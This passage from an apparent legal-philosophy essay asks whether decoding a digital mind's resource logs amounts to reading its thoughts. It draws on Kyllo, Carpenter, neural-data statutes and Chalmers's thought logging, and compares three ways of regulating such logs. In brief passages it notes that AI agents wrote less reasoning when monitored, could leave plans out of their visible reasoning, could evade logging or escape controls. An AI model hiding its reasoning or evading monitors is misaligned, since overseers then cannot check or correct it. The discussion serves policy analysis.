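If one overseer reads 1,000 tokens of a mind's private notes and another recovers 912 of them by decoding the routing trace, the rate in Nuriyev and Kulp's experiment, the two know nearly the same things and can use them in the same ways. The mind would have almost as much reason to object to the second overseer as to the first, so it is hard to see why only the first should need permission.

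This argument is stronger for digital minds than for people, because even someone with complete access to a digital mind's computation has to infer what it is thinking. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists an AI's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes over time. For a chess player, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

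A thought log would draw on far more information than a resource log does, including the system's structure and all its internal activity. But that information consists of numbers, and someone still has to work out which beliefs they represent. Chalmers compares this to a problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and wants if we knew every physical fact about him.

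Researchers can already do a little of this. One team trained a neural network to play the board game Othello, then trained decoders to identify from its internal activity which squares held black tiles. When researchers changed the activity so that a black tile registered as white, the network made moves that fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the activity represented the board, though that conclusion is still an inference.

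If every way of learning a digital mind's thoughts involves inference, the objection that "a guess is not access" doesn't distinguish reading logs from inspecting the mind directly. The two methods differ in how much information the observer starts with and how well the observer can check their conclusions. The Othello researchers could test their conclusions by changing the network's activity, which an observer with only a log can't do.

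The argument applies only to decoders reliable enough to provide knowledge. It works well for the wording in a routing trace but not for attitudes, which none of the logs in the earlier experiments revealed. But a log that nobody can interpret today may become readable years later if someone builds a better decoder.

### What the Supreme Court decided about inference

The agents in *Kyllo* scanned the house for a few minutes at 3:20 a.m., partly from a car across the street. They used the scan, informants' tips and utility bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 marijuana plants. The government argued that the imager had detected only heat from the outside of the house.

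Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has already left a building. He doubted that even radar that sees through walls would produce "an 8-by-10 Kodak glossy that needs no analysis". If the need for analysis excused the police, it would excuse most advanced surveillance. Scalia also cited *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which police inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court treated that monitoring as a search.

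In *Carpenter*, the government similarly argued that the cell-site records placed Carpenter's phone only within a large wedge of the city and so could not, on their own, put him at the robbery. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had already rejected the proposition that "inference insulates a search".

That phrase suggests more support for the "yes" side than the two cases provide. In a footnote in *Kyllo*, Scalia agreed with Stevens that an inference alone is not a search. The search was measuring the heat. Police therefore can't excuse an intrusive measurement by saying they had to interpret it. But *Kyllo* gives no reason to think that interpreting a record they already hold lawfully is a new search. On that reasoning, an overseer who had lawfully obtained a digital mind's power log could run a better decoder on it every year.

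Scalia also argued that how police learn something matters, even if they could have learned the same thing another way. They could find out how many people are in a house by watching it all year, he wrote, but that doesn't allow them to break in and count.

*Kyllo* might not help a mind in a data center. Scalia relied on the special status of the home, where "all details are intimate details", and distinguished an earlier case that had allowed enhanced aerial photography of an industrial complex. A court would probably see a data center as an industrial complex, even though it is the closest thing the mind has to a home. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are better precedents because they protect a kind of record wherever the person goes.

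### Neural data and other routes to the mind

Lawmakers have faced the same question about people. The employer in Horiuchi's example might have obtained the score from a wearable device that records brain signals, or from the applicant's writing and old social media posts. The score and the hiring decision could be identical, but some laws would treat the two cases differently.

California's definition of neural data covers measurements of nervous system activity and excludes information inferred from other sources. Colorado's also requires measurements of the nervous system. Chile's constitution requires legislators to give special protection to brain activity and information that comes from it.

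These boundaries are easy to apply. A regulator can usually tell whether a company is measuring someone's nervous system, and nobody has to worry that the law covers ordinary impressions of other people. But a company that wants to avoid the rules can switch to another source of data. Horiuchi cites a study in which Balliu and colleagues used passively collected smartphone data to predict how the severity of individuals' depression would change.

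Laws like these would give a digital mind almost no protection. An AI system has no nervous system, so even a complete record of its artificial neurons would fall outside both states' definitions. An emulated brain is a harder case, but its operator would be recording a simulated nervous system, and a court might well decide that this doesn't count.

Brown opposes protecting people only from neurotechnology. As Horiuchi reports, Brown distinguishes natural, digital and neurotechnological mind reading. Natural mind reading is interpreting other people's words and expressions, while digital mind reading relies on sources such as phone data. If the aim is to prevent unwanted access to someone's mental life, legal protection shouldn't depend on the method of access. This seems right about the harm, but a workable law still has to allow natural mind reading, so it can't use the harm alone to decide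 what to prohibit.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology takes a broader approach. Member states adopted it, and it entered into force on November 12, 2025 (Smedley (2025)). UNESCO says that it covers neural data and also other data that can be used to infer mental states. In it, UNESCO asks countries to consider treating both as sensitive personal data. The Recommendation is non-binding guidance for national policies (UN News (2025)), and countries decide exactly what would trigger a legal duty.

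In *The Right to Mental Privacy*, Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) argue that existing human rights law already protects people from having to reveal unexpressed thoughts. The right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers metadata because, once aggregated and analyzed, it may give insight into a person's behavior, relationships and identity. This reasoning is very close to the mosaic theory. The European Court of Human Rights likewise considers what results someone could obtain from a record and how they use it, as well as the kind of record it is.

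Governments can usually limit these rights for a purpose such as preventing crime, if the limit is necessary and proportionate. But the Covenant's right to hold opinions is absolute, and it includes the freedom not to express them. Opinions are attitudes, so the law's strongest protection covers the part of thought that resource logs have so far not revealed.

### Horiuchi's proposal to regulate the conclusion

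Horiuchi's August 2026 proposal would apply the same basic rule whatever the source of the data. It would cover a score, label or other output, whether or not it was true, if technology produced or shaped it, someone treated it as evidence about how a person thinks or feels, and someone could link it to an identifiable person.

Duties would apply when someone collects or elicits the data, when they draw a conclusion about a person, and when they use that conclusion. Consent at a later stage could not excuse secrecy at an earlier one. Seven yes-or-no questions would determine how strict the duties are. An app that tracked a user's mood on their own phone, with no outside access, would face the lightest duties, while a score that helped decide who gets a job would face the heaviest. If an employer secretly inferred an applicant's mental health and used the inference in hiring, the practice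 would be presumptively banned.

The proposal answers much of Stevens's objection by leaving out unaided human interpretation. An officer could still have a hunch, but a program that reached the same conclusion about thousands of people would face rules. The proposal would also cover false scores, which a law about "reading" minds might miss.

Horiuchi's proposal fits resource logs less well. It doesn't cover raw measurements until someone uses technology to turn them into claims about a mind, or sets up a system to do so. An operator could store detailed routing traces for years to balance its workload, and the proposal would apply only once someone prepared to decode them. Horiuchi describes the proposal as a classification device, and nobody has tested how it would work in practice. It also protects only persons, and a digital mind may not be one.

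### Whether a digital mind has the interest

Chalmers writes that logging people's thoughts without consent would violate their privacy rights, but few people think current AI systems have such rights. The standard view is that these systems are not conscious and don't matter morally for their own sake. Chalmers thinks some future systems may be conscious, fully reflective and rational, and arguably have moral status and rights similar to ours. In that case, logging their thoughts might violate their privacy, and we would have to weigh this against benefits such as preventing harm to people.

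The answer also depends on why privacy matters. Ligthart and colleagues describe three common views among philosophers: privacy matters because it supports freedom and autonomy, because people need it to flourish, or because intruding on someone fails to respect them as a being with their own aims.

The argument from freedom might apply to a digital mind that avoided certain ideas because it knew someone was watching. OpenAI's agents wrote less reasoning when they knew about a monitor, but that alone doesn't show they lost anything they valued, since a system could learn to write less just because that earned a better score. The argument from respect applies only to a mind with aims of its own, and the argument from flourishing only to one whose life can go well or badly. Resource logs can't show whether a system has such aims or such a life.

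An emulated brain has a stronger claim to privacy than most AI systems, at least if it works and behaves like a particular person. Its logs could also expose that person. If the emulation remembered a secret from before the copying, someone who decoded the memory would learn the person's secret, even if the emulation had no rights.

Other people's privacy can also matter when the system is an ordinary language model. Chalmers compares logging an AI that someone is using to monitoring private conversations or a journal. Most of the experiments on language models recovered users' questions and the answers, so there is reason to protect those logs whether or not the model has a mind.

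If a mind has a right to keep its thoughts private, a copy of it presumably has the same right, so an observer who trains a decoder on the copy intrudes on the copy in order to intrude on the original. The copy might consent, but it is unclear why its consent should bind the original, whose logs the decoder would then be used to interpret.

### The overseer's case for access

Stevens thought that officials should not have to turn their equipment away from heat, smoke or radiation that might reveal a danger to the community. He called monitoring such emissions "an entirely reasonable public service". An overseer could make the same argument for monitoring a data center's power draw. An AI system can leave its plans out of its written reasoning, but its power and memory use may be harder to hide.

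The case is strong for current systems. If they have no privacy rights, the main opposing interests are those of users and developers. There would still be a case even if a digital mind had the same rights as a person, since courts can already require witnesses to reveal what they remember about a crime.

However, Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging. A resource log would give an overseer even less information than a thought log, so access might provide less safety than its supporters expect.

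### Three rules for resource logs

A law could limit how much of a log anyone may collect, protect every log of a certain kind starting with the first entry, or allow collection but restrict decoding and use. The table applies each rule to earlier examples.

| Example | Limit on quantity | Protection of a whole kind | Limits on decoding and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS tracking of Jones's Jeep for 28 days | Protects him only after the limit | Protects him from the first reading | Could stop police from matching the log to his phone records |
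| One call to a hotline for a single disease | No protection | Protects the caller if the law covers call records | Could forbid inferring a diagnosis |
| Two hours of Chatrie's location | No protection unless the limit is very low | Protects him | Depends on whether finding suspects is an approved use |
| Naperville's 15-minute meter readings | Could require longer intervals or earlier deletion | Protects residents, though the court still allowed collection | The city could bill customers but not look for grow lights |
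| Three seconds of a routing trace | No protection unless the limit is very low | Protects the text | The operator could balance its workload but not reconstruct the text |
| A digital mind's hourly log for a year | Could hide its habits | Protects it only if the law covers billing records | An overseer could check total computing but not study the mind's schedule |

#### A limit on quantity

Kerr's objection that nobody can say where the line falls applies to a limit on quantity, but for computer logs such a limit can at least have a clear meaning. Suppose the law allowed 1,000 bits of log an hour for a mind that writes 180,000 tokens an hour. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, the log could hold less than 0.6% of the information in the text. The same 1,000 bits could be enough to identify a hundred topics from a list of a thousand, so the limit protects wording much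 better than topics.

A limit on such records would have to restrict what the operator stores as well as what an overseer requests. At 50 tokens a second, three seconds of a routing trace could expose about 137 of 150 tokens. If the operator kept the full trace, the overseer could choose which three seconds to see, as police did with the two hours in *Chatrie*.

The limit would severely restrict the overseer. Rahman and Tajdari's program for detecting hidden training reads nine counters every second. If each counter can take 128 values, or seven bits, the program needs up to 9 × 7 × 3,600 = 226,800 bits an hour, more than 200 times the limit. A limit loose enough for this program would allow more bits than the mind's text contains, assuming one bit per token.

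#### Protection of a whole kind

Protecting a whole kind of record gives everyone a rule they can follow in advance, an advantage the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Chatrie*. Scalia had made a related point in *Kyllo*, that how sophisticated equipment is doesn't determine how intimate the details it reveals are. A crude thermal imager might show when someone takes a bath each night, while a better device might show only that someone had left a closet light on. Similarly, a coarse record of network addresses might reveal a mind's contact with a law firm, while a detailed power log might reveal nothing.

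Choosing which kinds of records a law should cover is difficult. Justice Kennedy complained in his *Carpenter* dissent that police could still obtain months or years of credit card purchases and phone calls without a warrant, but not a week of rough location data. A law that covered routing traces but not chip activity might have the same flaw, because chip activity could also reveal which experts a model used. A law that covered all power readings would include a data center's yearly energy total, which reveals almost nothing about any one mind.

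An overseer would also have to justify each request. If that meant getting a warrant based on evidence of wrongdoing, it would rule out Shavit's random inspections, which depend on checking chips without suspecting anyone. A court might allow such inspections anyway, as the Seventh Circuit allowed Naperville to collect meter readings without a warrant for purposes other than prosecution. *Carpenter* lets police skip the warrant in emergencies such as bomb threats or child abductions, and an overseer with signs that an AI system was escaping its controls could have a similar exception.

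#### Limits on decoding and use

Of the three rules, limits on decoding and use let the overseer keep the most data. They are also the only ones that directly restrict linking records someone already holds, such as Jones's GPS log and phone records. Legislators would have to write these limits, because American search law does not treat an inference alone as a search and so offers little help.

The law on drug-sniffing dogs offers one model. The Supreme Court has held that a sniff that reveals only whether narcotics are present is not a search, and Stevens argued in *Kyllo* that the same should apply to equipment that identifies only illegal activity. A program that reported only whether a chip was secretly training a model would come close to such equipment. But a false alarm could lead the overseer to request the full log, so the law would also need rules for what may happen after an alarm.

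The drawback is delay. If a new kind of misuse appeared, the overseer might have to wait for permission to run a new decoder on a log it already had, and a misbehaving system could do damage in the meantime.

The danger to the mind is that someone breaks the rules, as Sacramento's utility did when it shared customers' data with police. Secret decoding would be even harder to detect, because anyone with a copy of the log could do it without leaving a trace on the original. Keeping the log in a sealed environment would reduce this risk, at some expense.

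A mind might also object to the log's existence, even if nobody ever decoded it. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights similarly holds that collecting people's data is enough to affect their privacy, because they lose some control over the information. Stevens made the same point in *Karo*, writing that a bathtub is less private when the plumber is present, "even if his back is turned". Scalia later quoted the passage against him.
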